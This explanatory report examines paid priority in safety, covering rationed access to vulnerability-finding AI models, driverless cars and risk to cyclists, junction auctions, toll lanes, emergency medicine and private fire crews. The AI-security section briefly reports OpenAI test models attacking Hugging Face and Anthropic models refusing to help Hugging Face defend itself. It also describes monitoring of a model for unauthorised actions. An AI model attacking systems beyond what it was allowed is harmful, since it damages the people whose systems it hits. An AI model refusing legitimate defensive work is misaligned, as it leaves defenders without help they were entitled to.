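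The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the intrusion on a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". The hackers had a digital signing key that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021, and a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed the key to open accounts it should never have opened. The charge for logs didn't let the hackers in, but it meant that only customers with the premium service could see the log that revealed the intrusion. The State Department had in effect paid Microsoft extra for the means to detect Microsoft's own failure.

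The board recommended that cloud companies routinely supply the logs needed to detect and investigate intrusions "without additional charge". Microsoft had already announced in July 2023, soon after it disclosed the attack, that customers with standard licences would get more detailed logs, including records of access to email, at no extra cost. Storing logs costs money, but the speed of the decision suggests that cost had not been the main obstacle to providing them.

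### Early access to AI that finds security flaws

In 2026 AI companies began to ration a newer kind of protection, early access to their best models, which can find software flaws that people have missed for decades. An organisation with early access can repair its systems before attackers learn where they are weak. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give its model Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group of defenders. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

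The first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many in fields such as power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages that September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted security work, and was to reach paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got its full cybersecurity abilities. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that the testers included the US government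 and others responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI has since taken a similar approach with a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that it is going first to a small number of approved customers.

| Stage in 2026 | Who got access | Main criterion | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
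| Anthropic, April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Building or maintaining critical software | Up to $100 million in free credits, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens |
| Anthropic, June | About 150 more organisations | For most, a major attack could affect over 100 million people | No entry fee mentioned |
| Anthropic, August | Business customers, who received scan results only | An Enterprise plan | Ordinary token charges |
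| OpenAI, September | The US government and unnamed alpha testers | Protecting critical infrastructure | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, October | Verified security workers and organisations | Proof of identity and of security work | A paid plan or account |

Both companies limit access because a model that can find flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers to exploit. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic said the greatest danger comes from letting people prompt a model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested repair cannot steer the model towards an attack, so Anthropic could offer scans to its business customers in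 August while still restricting access to the model.

Less precise safeguards can leave defenders without help during an attack. When OpenAI's test models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's models. Forlini reports that they refused and that the company had to use an open-source Chinese model instead.

### Whether payment bought a place

The published criteria are closer to need-based priority than to paid priority. Anthropic ranked organisations by how many people an attack could hurt, and paid for much of the first partners' use. No public evidence shows that either company admitted a large customer ahead of a more exposed organisation that paid less.

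But the evidence would be hard to find. OpenAI's testers are mostly anonymous, and Anthropic described its June partners by industry without naming them. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They run software that much of the world depends on, so they would have qualified anyway, but an outsider can't tell whether the business relationship helped. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Large companies usually have more staff for lobbying than a rural water utility does.

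Under the current rules, access to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* depends partly on payment. The programme is open to individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, but not to anyone on the free plan. Its two higher levels, for staging test attacks, require an Enterprise or developer account. Companies that want to test their own systems at the middle level must also prove they have a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bounty scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. They need background checks and phishing-resistant logins too.

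Most of these requirements make sense for a tool that could do great damage if someone stole it, but they also favour organisations that already spend a lot on security. The rule against free accounts is harder to justify on safety grounds, because Anthropic already checks individual applicants' government identity documents and could do the same for people who pay nothing. The cost of computing is a better reason for the rule, and credits could cover it for defenders who can't pay.

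### Who stays exposed while others patch

Whether early access helps outsiders depends on which software the insiders repair. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, everyone who installs the update is safer. When a bank fixes software that only it uses, only the bank and its customers benefit. A hospital with its own old booking system gains nothing from either repair.

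Some outsiders could end up worse off. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a repair changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. They may also turn from well-defended targets to easier ones. These risks don't justify stopping insiders from making repairs, but they are reasons to help slower organisations soon afterwards. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was already describing checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the bottleneck. It had admitted about 200 organisations, but expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need advanced tools.

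Both companies subsidise some of the defenders who can't pay. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that includes cheaper access for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). These organisations have long lacked staff and time as well as money, so a discount will do little for those that have nobody to install the repairs.

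### Whether extras pay for everyone's safety later

Companies can defend safety extras by arguing that early buyers pay to develop features that everyone later gets. This argument is weaker when the maker already knows a feature is worth having, because selling it as an extra spreads the development cost over fewer cars. Suppose a warning system costs $50 million to develop and $20 to fit in each car. If 100,000 buyers choose it as an option, each must pay $520 to cover the cost. If the maker fits it to all of its million cars, the cost is only $70 a car. The argument works better for an unproven feature, because early buyers show whether it works and the maker doesn't risk the whole $50 million before finding out.

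A company that makes an optional safety feature standard can no longer charge extra for it, so it has a reason to delay the change, much as a seller of priority gains from a slow queue.

The argument doesn't fit Boeing, which had already developed the alert and included it in the approved design. Microsoft did make a paid protection more widely available, but the timing suggests it did so because of the intrusion rather than because the logs had paid for themselves.

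AI security tools fit somewhat better with the argument that early buyers fund protection that other users get later. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations in April, then in October to anyone with a paid plan who could pass its checks. But it had given the first users credits, so they were hardly financing the work, and it attributed the wider release to better safeguards. Competition would probably have ended the early users' advantage anyway, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, but that doesn't show that the money pays for protection that other users will get.

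Companies can also pay for protection out of general income. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever an outside user's task involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Customers don't have to buy that monitoring separately, and it also protects people whose systems the model might otherwise damage.

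## Vehicles and routes that favour the paying passenger

Automatic braking protects the people in a car as well as the people in front of it, but other ways of helping passengers leave someone else worse off. A car can lower its passengers' risk by raising a cyclist's, or save them a minute by making other drivers wait. A company could charge for protection in a crash or for right of way. A driver who gives up right of way loses a few seconds, which a small payment could make up for, but a cyclist exposed to extra crash risk may be killed, and will probably never learn that her risk went up.

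### How ordinary driving spreads risk

A driverless car is always adjusting its speed, its distance from the car in front and its position in the lane, and each adjustment divides a small risk among the people nearby. These adjustments matter more than the dilemmas that public debate has mostly focused on, in which a car must hit one person or another. Such dilemmas are rare, because a car that detects the danger early enough to select whom it hits can usually brake instead.

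Driving faster saves the passenger time, but if the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the injury. Following closely stops other drivers from cutting in, but makes a collision with the car ahead more likely. A car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road can keep closer to the cyclist or to the oncoming lorries.

In an invented example, cars overtake cyclists a billion times, and 10 passengers and 20 cyclists die when the cars keep to the middle of the available space. If the cars instead move half a metre towards the cyclists, 5 passengers and 40 cyclists die. The passengers' risk halves, but 15 more people die in total. This problem is hard to see because deaths are so rare that no single overtaking looks like a decision about anyone's life. Someone investigating one of the deaths would find only that the car passed rather close.

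A company that sold that lane position as an upgrade would be selling priority, and cyclists would be less safe as a result. A paired test could detect this more easily than it could detect priority in a taxi queue. Researchers could ride the same streets with and without the upgrade and measure the car's speed, its following distance and the room it leaves for cyclists.

### What people say they would buy

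Surveys suggest that people would buy a car that puts its passengers first. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) describes six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. Each participant earned 25 cents for judging imaginary crashes, most involving a driverless car that could save pedestrians by killing its own passengers.

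In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

People were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, they rated how likely they would be to buy one on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, but 19 for a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save a larger number of pedestrians. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

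Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people would like other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own to protect them. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but most participants didn't want one. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers warned that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept people from switching to safer driverless cars.

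Participants were answering about cars that nobody could buy in 2015, and none of them had to pay for a preference. The scenarios also made it certain who would die. A real buyer would compare tiny risks, like those in the cyclist example, and might not pay much to halve hers. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that opinion on such a new subject might change.

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from the surveys, because they may not reflect real situations. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car instead. Participants generally spared as many people as they could, in an experiment that included a self-sacrifice condition. This matches what survey respondents called moral, but the experiment didn't test what people would buy.

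*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that in the original surveys, people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised deaths. Since most cars carry only a driver, the conflict may be smaller than it appears. But a household usually buys one car for all its trips, so a parent may choose it with the children in mind even if they also drive it to work alone.

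In 2016 Mercedes-Benz seemed to promise what the buyers in these surveys wanted. Fortune (2016) reported that Christoph von Hugo, an executive at the company, had said its future driverless cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. "Save the one in the car," he told *Car and Driver*. Part of his argument was that if a car can be sure of preventing only one death, it should prevent that one.

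According to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Mercedes-Benz's owner, Daimler, soon said that the quotation was wrong, that it had never decided in favour of occupants and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had notified it of a mistake.

Von Hugo hadn't proposed charging extra for this protection, so the episode isn't a case of paid priority, but it does show why carmakers avoid the subject. Jalopnik observed that a carmaker sounds monstrous if it promises to save its passengers and may lose buyers if it promises to save pedestrians. A company that did favour its passengers would therefore have good reason not to say so.

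### Purchases that already move risk

People already move risk onto strangers when they buy heavy vehicles. When a heavy car hits a light one, the light car's speed changes more sharply, so its occupants tend to suffer worse injuries. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated that for a struck car of a given weight, an extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) in the striking vehicle raises the risk of death in the struck car by 40 to 50%. If 2 in every 1,000 such collisions would otherwise kill someone in the struck car, the extra weight raises the number to about 3.

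Anderson and Auffhammer put the total cost of accidents to other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents on every gallon of petrol. They used police reports of collisions in eight states, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a summary of an earlier version of their study. The average car on American roads in 2008 was about 530 pounds heavier than 20 years before. The earlier version also found that being hit by a pickup, SUV or minivan was even more dangerous.

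In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), Michelle White estimated that for each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. As more people buy large vehicles, small cars become more dangerous, which gives their owners a reason to buy large vehicles too. This arms race works much like a queue in which every purchase of priority slows the ordinary line.

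A heavy car shifts risk onto other people, but it isn't paid priority, because no system decides whom to protect. Purchases of heavy cars are stronger evidence than the surveys, because the buyers spent real money. They may have wanted space or towing power rather than protection, but the people they hit were worse off either way.

A private purchase can also protect strangers. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, found that car thefts fell sharply in cities where LoJack was on sale. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so stealing any car became riskier. LoJack buyers got less than a tenth of the total benefit.

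A visible steering-wheel lock may send the thief to the next car. It matters whether a purchase reduces danger or only redirects it. Software that detects pedestrians sooner reduces the danger for everyone, but software that keeps the car away from lorries by driving closer to cyclists shifts the danger onto the cyclists.

### What carmakers and robotaxi companies sell now

No public evidence shows that any carmaker or robotaxi company sells extra protection in a crash by putting other people at greater risk, or sells a faster route that it withholds from other customers. Waymo moves Premier members up the queue for a car, but the membership's terms don't change the route or how the car drives once the member is inside.

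Tesla comes closer with its optional driver-assistance system. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, describes five speed profiles that a driver can choose. In Sloth, the default, the car stays under the speed limit. In Hurry it drives faster and changes lanes more often, and in Mad Max it does more of both. An earlier version also let drivers influence the gap to the car ahead. InsideEVs reported that two of that version's three profiles allowed the car to roll illegally through stop signs, a feature that Tesla removed in a 2022 recall.

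The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max after some drivers said that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). The agency added that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for the driving.

A Belgian road-safety group later tested Tesla's system around Brussels. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the system also tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) gives the average speed as 44 km/h. A car at that speed has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian it hit would suffer most of the harm.

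At the time, Tesla's European software could exceed speed limits by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved a 10% margin in November at Tesla's request, which would lower the maximum in such a zone to 33 km/h.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, had objected to any such margin. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), it asked European governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) gives 15 December as the new date for a meeting on EU-wide approval, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote may take place then.

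Tesla's customers pay for the whole system, not just the Mad Max profile, and the driver chooses the profile and is responsible for the result. A robotaxi has no driver to take responsibility. If its operator offered members a faster profile, the operator would be selling them saved time in a way that leaves people on the street worse off. Tesla's existing menu of profiles shows that this would be technically easy.

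### Bidding to cross a junction

On most roads, right of way depends on signs, signals and who arrived first, and emergency vehicles go ahead because of need. Some American drivers once bought transmitters that turned traffic lights green by imitating the signal from an ambulance or fire engine. In 2005 Congress made it a crime to sell the devices to ordinary drivers.

Driverless cars could make a legal market in right of way practical, because their software can bid in a fraction of a second. A simple auction at a junction might work like this:

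1. Each approaching car tells the junction's computer where it is going and how much it will pay to cross next.
2. The computer picks the highest bidder, along with any other cars that can safely cross at the same time.
3. Those cars cross, and the highest bidder pays the highest bid that it beat.
4. The remaining cars bid again, together with any new arrivals.

Suppose four cars arrive almost together from different directions. Their paths all cross, and each car needs three seconds to clear the junction.

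| Car, in order of arrival | Bid | Wait without the auction | Wait with the auction | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 cents | 0 seconds | 6 seconds | Nothing |
| B | Nothing | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | Nothing |
| C | 40 cents | 6 seconds | 0 seconds | 10 cents |
| D | 10 cents | 9 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 cents |

C and D each save six seconds, and A and B each lose six. The total wait is 18 seconds either way. If a fifth car arrives and bids 20 cents before B has crossed, B waits even longer, and on a busy road it might never get through. In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (2013), Dustin Carlino, Stephen Boyles and Peter Stone tested junction auctions in simulated cities. To address this problem, they added a "system agent" that places its own bids to keep travel times reasonable for drivers with little money. A limit on how long any car can wait would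 also help, as would giving everyone equal credits to bid with instead of money.

An auction can also increase the total wait. If five cars could cross together in three seconds but a high bidder from the side road goes first, the bidder saves three seconds and the five cars lose 15 in total. Kleinrock's conservation law doesn't prevent this, because a junction can serve several cars at once. A sensible auction would add up the five cars' bids, but a rich enough driver on the side road could still outbid them.

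No city appears to run such auctions on public roads, but a robotaxi company could favour its members without one. When two of its cars meet at a junction without signals, it could have the non-member's car give way to the member's. Outsiders would need the company's records to tell whether it did so regularly.

### Toll lanes and residential shortcuts

Drivers already buy faster trips in express lanes, where the toll often rises with demand to keep traffic moving. The effect on drivers who don't pay depends partly on whether the lanes are newly built. In 1995 a private company opened new toll lanes in the middle of State Route 91 in Southern California. These added capacity, so at first drivers in the ordinary lanes kept the road space they had and shared it with fewer cars.

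But the company had an interest in the ordinary road staying slow, and its contract with the state restricted improvements to that road that might draw drivers away from the toll lanes. In 2003 Orange County's transport authority bought the lanes for $207.5 million, which freed it from the restriction.

In 2011 Georgia instead converted an existing carpool lane on Interstate 85 near Atlanta into a toll lane. Cars carrying two people had used the lane free but now had to pay or join the ordinary traffic. Drivers who moved to the ordinary lanes were worse off because others could pay for the space, so the scheme fails the fixed-capacity test.

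Tolls can help everyone even without new lanes, because a jammed road carries fewer cars an hour than a moving one. Jonathan Hall showed in *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes* (2018) that a well-designed toll on some of a highway's lanes can leave all drivers better off, even before anyone spends the revenue. The result is theoretical and depends on the toll preventing enough congestion to make up for the space that non-payers lose.

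Some evidence also suggests that people who pay are in a hurry that day. In *Avoiding Traffic Congestion Externalities?* (2020), Antonio Bento, Kevin Roth and Andrew Waxman found that drivers using express lanes in Los Angeles paid largely for urgency, such as the need to arrive on time, rather than a steady amount for each minute saved. This supports the case for selling priority, but a driver who is just as late and can't afford the toll stays in the slow lanes.

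Faster routes suggested by navigation apps can burden people who aren't travelling. In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (2016), Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen modelled the apps' use in Los Angeles. As more drivers followed the apps, the average trip became shorter, but more traffic left the highways for local streets. In 2018 Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour to keep such drivers out.

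The apps generally offer these shortcuts free, so this isn't paid priority. But a shortcut stops being useful when too many people take it, which would give the app's maker a reason to reserve it for subscribers. Residents might even prefer that, because fewer cars would pass their homes, but the drivers left on the highway would have more reason to complain.

### Rules on whom a car may endanger

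An ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. When a crash is unavoidable, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but not offsetting one victim against another. They also say that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which would rule out a paid upgrade that protected passengers by sacrificing a bystander.

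The commission's rules were only advice, but Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is binding. It requires such vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above property and animals. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law omits the commission's rule about uninvolved people. A court would probably have to decide whether a paid membership counts as a personal characteristic, since it is unlike age or sex. The ban on weighing lives also applies only when the danger is unavoidable, so it does little about a car that routinely passes too close to cyclists.

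An expert group advising the European Commission dealt with everyday risk more directly in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Jean-François Bonnefon, who had worked on the surveys, chaired the group. The group recommended that driverless cars behave more carefully around vulnerable people such as cyclists, so that those people do not have to adapt to the cars, and that no category of road user face more risk from driverless cars than from human drivers.

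That second recommendation could allow companies to sell priority. Suppose that in a billion overtakings, human drivers kill 40 cyclists, driverless cars kill 20, and the same driverless cars with a paid upgrade kill 30. The upgraded cars meet the recommendation because they are safer for cyclists than human drivers, but they kill ten more cyclists than they would without the upgrade.

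## Triage by medical need and triage by payment

Hospitals also divide risk among strangers, but they do it openly. When an American emergency department is busy, a nurse gives each new patient a level from 1 to 5 according to how urgent the case looks. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go first. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff can quickly treat problems such as a sprained wrist. Patients at level 3 usually wait longest (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, 2026).

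Payment can upset this order in several ways. A clerk might check a patient's insurance before a nurse sees her, so that some people never get a triage level. The triage score might count paid membership, or something that tends to go with money. Or a hospital might leave the queue unchanged but sell separate access to the same doctors.

### Treatment first, the bill later

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), which became US law on 7 April 1986, deals with the clerk. Many states already required hospitals to give emergency care regardless of payment, and so did a federal law of 1946. *EMTALA and the pediatric emergency department* attributes the new law partly to the "obvious impotence" of the old ones. EMTALA covers hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and nearly all do. It sets out what must happen:

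1. The hospital screens anyone who comes to its emergency department and asks for help.
2. If the person has an emergency condition, the hospital stabilises it as far as its staff and facilities allow.
3. If it can't, it follows strict rules for a safe transfer to another hospital.

A hospital may not delay screening or stabilising treatment to ask how the patient will pay, according to Relias Media's *The law*. Nor may it delay them to wait for an insurer's approval, according to *EMTALA guidelines here's what your ED needs to know*.

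EMTALA therefore guarantees a baseline service that doesn't depend on money, though the hospital can still send a bill. The guarantee lasts only a short time. The hospital must stop a cancer patient's internal bleeding, but EMTALA doesn't require it to give her chemotherapy.

There is little evidence on how well hospitals obey the law. StatPearls, a medical reference work, notes that most violations and penalties involving individual doctors concerned on-call specialists who declined to see emergency patients. This suggests that violations are more likely after check-in, when a patient needs a specialist who isn't in the building. But penalties cover only detected violations, so they don't show how often violations occur. A hospital that made uninsured people wait an extra hour might never appear in the figures, and researchers can't easily test for such delays by sending in people who fake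 the same emergency but differ in insurance.

StatPearls also says that hospitals must give patients with comparable symptoms the same screening and stabilising treatment, whatever their ability to pay. Selling members a place ahead of equally sick patients would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

### Concierge medicine and the patients left behind

Outside emergencies, American doctors may sell access. In concierge medicine, patients pay a membership fee, which insurance doesn't cover, for longer visits, shorter waits for appointments and a doctor who is easier to reach. Becker's Hospital Review's *Research points to concerns amid growing concierge medicine trend* reports fees ranging from $199 a year at Amazon's One Medical to $10,000 or more at Massachusetts General Hospital.

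*Big bump in concierge direct primary* (2025) reports that Jane Zhu and colleagues counted 1,658 concierge or direct primary care practices (the latter is a similar membership model) in 2018 and 3,036 in 2023. The number of clinicians in them rose from 3,935 to 7,021. The number of practices with corporate backing grew much faster, by 576%. That growth worries even a defender of the model, writing in KevinMD's *Concierge medicine access is it really the problem* (2026). Investors want practices to grow, which tends to mean more patients per doctor and shorter visits.

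One large concierge network limits its doctors to 600 patients each, while the national average for comparable doctors is about 2,300. When a doctor with an average list joins the network, about 1,700 people have to go elsewhere. Becker's Hospital Review reports that people who can't afford the fee may struggle to find a doctor who is taking patients, and that many end up relying on pharmacy clinics, urgent care or emergency departments.

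Patients who stay with a practice when it switches to concierge medicine tend to need less care. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study in which patients who chose concierge medicine had higher incomes and fewer chronic conditions. A year after switching, their health spending was over 25% higher than a comparison group's. The study found little evidence that the risk of dying differed between patients who enrolled and patients who left the practice. This is mildly reassuring about the patients who left, although death rates wouldn't show longer waits or missed check-ups. KevinMD's *Concierge medicine exclusive access or equity dilemma* (2024) argues that the study's five years were too short to show a clinical difference.

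The same article gives the best defense of concierge medicine, which is that the fees may add capacity by keeping older doctors working and making primary care pay well enough to compete with specialties.

Suppose 100 doctors each cut their lists from 2,300 patients to 600. Each doctor who would otherwise have carried on as before leaves 1,700 people without a doctor, while each who would otherwise have retired keeps 600 patients who would have lost theirs. The switch therefore leaves fewer people with a doctor unless at least about 74 of the 100 would otherwise have retired. This calculation ignores the better care that members may get and any young doctors whom the higher pay attracts. Even so, three quarters is a high share, and Zhu says there is "very little empirical evidence" on the trend as a whole.

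### The Cambie case

Canadian courts spent years on the same question. In British Columbia, the Medicare Protection Act bans private insurance for services that the public plan covers. The ban and the act's other limits together make a parallel private market unviable, as the law firm Torys explains in *BC Court of Appeal upholds legislation preventing parallel private healthcare services* (2022). Brian Day, who opened the private Cambie Surgery Centre in 1996, led a challenge to the law. The plaintiffs argued that it violated patients' constitutional rights to life, liberty and security by stopping them from buying care that the public system couldn't provide in time.

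After a four-year trial, Justice John Steeves ruled against them in 2020. He found that people in British Columbia faced well-documented delays for non-emergency surgery and that private clinics could reduce some of those delays. But he also found that a parallel private market would lengthen waits in the public system. iNFOnews' *B.C. Court of Appeal rejects private health care, says Charter breach OK* reports that he relied on expert evidence.

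The province's Court of Appeal upheld the law on 15 July 2022. A majority found no breach of the patients' rights, and according to the law firm BLG (2022), the whole panel agreed that any breach would have been justified. The judges accepted that people with money had a serious interest in avoiding a wait that raised their risk of death. They weighed this against the trial judge's finding that, without the law, public patients "may wait longer and may not receive the medical care they need" (quoted in Law360 Canada's *B.C. Appeal Court decision not ‘slam dunk’ for public health care*). The Supreme Court of Canada later declined to hear an appeal, so the ruling stands, but the Court did not endorse its reasoning.

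The finding about waits was a forecast because the market it concerned didn't legally exist. Evidence from other provinces is limited and hard to interpret. SPON's *What the end of the Cambie legal saga means*, which argues against private payment, says that public waits in Saskatchewan "likely grew longer" as private work drew specialised staff away. Waits can also grow because more people need care, so the cause is uncertain.

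Day said he opened his centre to create operating-room time for surgeons who couldn't get it in hospitals. That is a good argument if operating rooms are what the public system lacks. A surgeon who is idle on Thursdays because her hospital has no free operating room can treat more people if someone builds her one. But she also needs an anaesthetist and nurses. If they give up a public shift to join her, the private patient's operation replaces a public patient's. Private payment adds capacity when it buys whatever was scarce, or brings in staff who would otherwise not be working.

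### Private fire crews

Fires force the same choice within minutes. During the January 2025 Los Angeles fires, a Pacific Palisades resident asked on X for private firefighters to protect his home and offered to "pay any amount". The post went viral (Wamsley, 2025, *Private firefighters are helping out in LA wildfires. It raises ethical questions*).

Most private fire crews work for government agencies or for insurers, for which a preventive visit costs less than replacing a house. Chico News & Review's *Private firefighters are increasingly popular with insurers* quotes a manager at one firm, Capstone, who said that 90% of its work was prevention, such as moving a woodpile away from a wall. Such work takes nothing from the neighbours and may protect them, because fire can spread from one house to the next.

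The dispute in Los Angeles was over shared resources, above all water. Hydrants ran dry, and critics accused private crews of draining them. Many of the crews replied that they brought their own water or pumped it from clients' swimming pools, according to Newser's *Pro vs. Private Firefighters*. State assemblyman Isaac Bryan introduced a bill to ban private crews from public hydrants. Water Education Foundation's *California bill would ban private firefighters from using hydrants, cites public good* reports that he didn't object to rich people paying for protection, but said private use could have contributed to the shortage.

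Bloomberg Law's *LA Fire Hydrants Running Dry Adds to Challenges in Taming Blazes* (2025) reported a more convincing explanation, that city water systems aren't designed for fires of that size. If so, the hydrants would have run dry even without private crews, although a crew could still have lowered the pressure on a particular street. The result of the fixed-capacity test depends on where a crew gets its water. A crew pumping from a client's pool takes no water from the house next door, unless public firefighters would have used the pool.

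Access to the fire zone is another shared resource. The president of the state firefighters' union called private crews "a liability", saying they lacked the training and equipment for urban fires. Public commanders need to know who is behind the fire line, because a trapped private crew will need rescuing. California already had a law on private crews, and CalMatters reported during the fires that agencies were reviewing how well it worked.

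A fire department can also sell protection itself. South Fulton, a small city in Tennessee, offered fire protection to people outside its limits for $75 a year. Gene Cranick hadn't paid when his home caught fire in 2010. AP's *Firefighters let home burn down; owner didn't pay fee* reports that the department let it burn, but when the fire threatened to spread, firefighters protected a neighbour who had paid. Cranick said the firefighters wet the fence line and "watched it burn", according to MSNBC's *No pay, no spray* (2010).

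About a year later, Tennessee firefighters let another household's home burn. The mayor, David Crocker, said that if the city made one exception, nobody would pay the fee and the city couldn't fund the fire department, as KEYJ's *Why Did Tennessee Firefighters Let a Home Burn?* reports.

Once the firefighters were at the fence, saving Cranick's home would probably have done the subscribers very little harm. His loss resembles the missing roof on Dupuit's third-class carriages, since it made him worse off without helping anyone that night. The mayor was reasonably worried about the following year's budget, but the city could have put out the fire and then sent a bill much larger than $75, which would have left people with a reason to subscribe. EMTALA works roughly like that, but some patients can't pay afterwards, and hospitals have to absorb the loss. A tax would avoid both problems, though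 people outside the city limits would have to agree to one.

### AI that sorts calls, patients and messages

About 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to Carey (2026), in *Survey*. The 740 emergency communications workers who responded wanted it to start with routine jobs, such as transcribing and translating calls. But in Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to medical 911 calls since December 2023 and prompted dispatchers to refer some callers to nurses in Texas instead of sending an ambulance. GeekWire reports that the Fire Department used the software for more than two years without telling the public.

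The Seattle Fire Department (2022) presented the nurse line as triage by need. It expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year, many from people who would do better with an urgent-care clinic or a video appointment. It expected this to keep ambulances free for others.

But American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, also runs the nurse line. The city charged it almost $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2021. The response-time standards don't apply to calls sent to the nurse line, Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*, so the contractor has a financial reason to want dispatchers to classify calls as minor. EMS1 describes a caller who was sent to the nurse line and called 911 again eight minutes after her first call. She couldn't walk to her door to unlock it, and said the nurse hadn't asked about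 that. One case doesn't show how often nurses miss such things. City officials are considering whether to track ambulance waits.

The department's medical director credits the prompts with an increase in transfers, so they influence what dispatchers decide even if, as Corti says, trained dispatchers make every decision. Nobody in Seattle paid to go first, so this isn't paid priority, but it shows that a contractor's finances can conflict with callers' needs even without such payments.

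Hospitals buy triage software partly because faster departments earn more. Levin and colleagues studied a tool in three emergency departments of one health system. The tool predicts each patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or admission, then suggests a triage level, which the nurse can overrule. It uses the patient's age, sex, way of arriving, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems, but not insurance.

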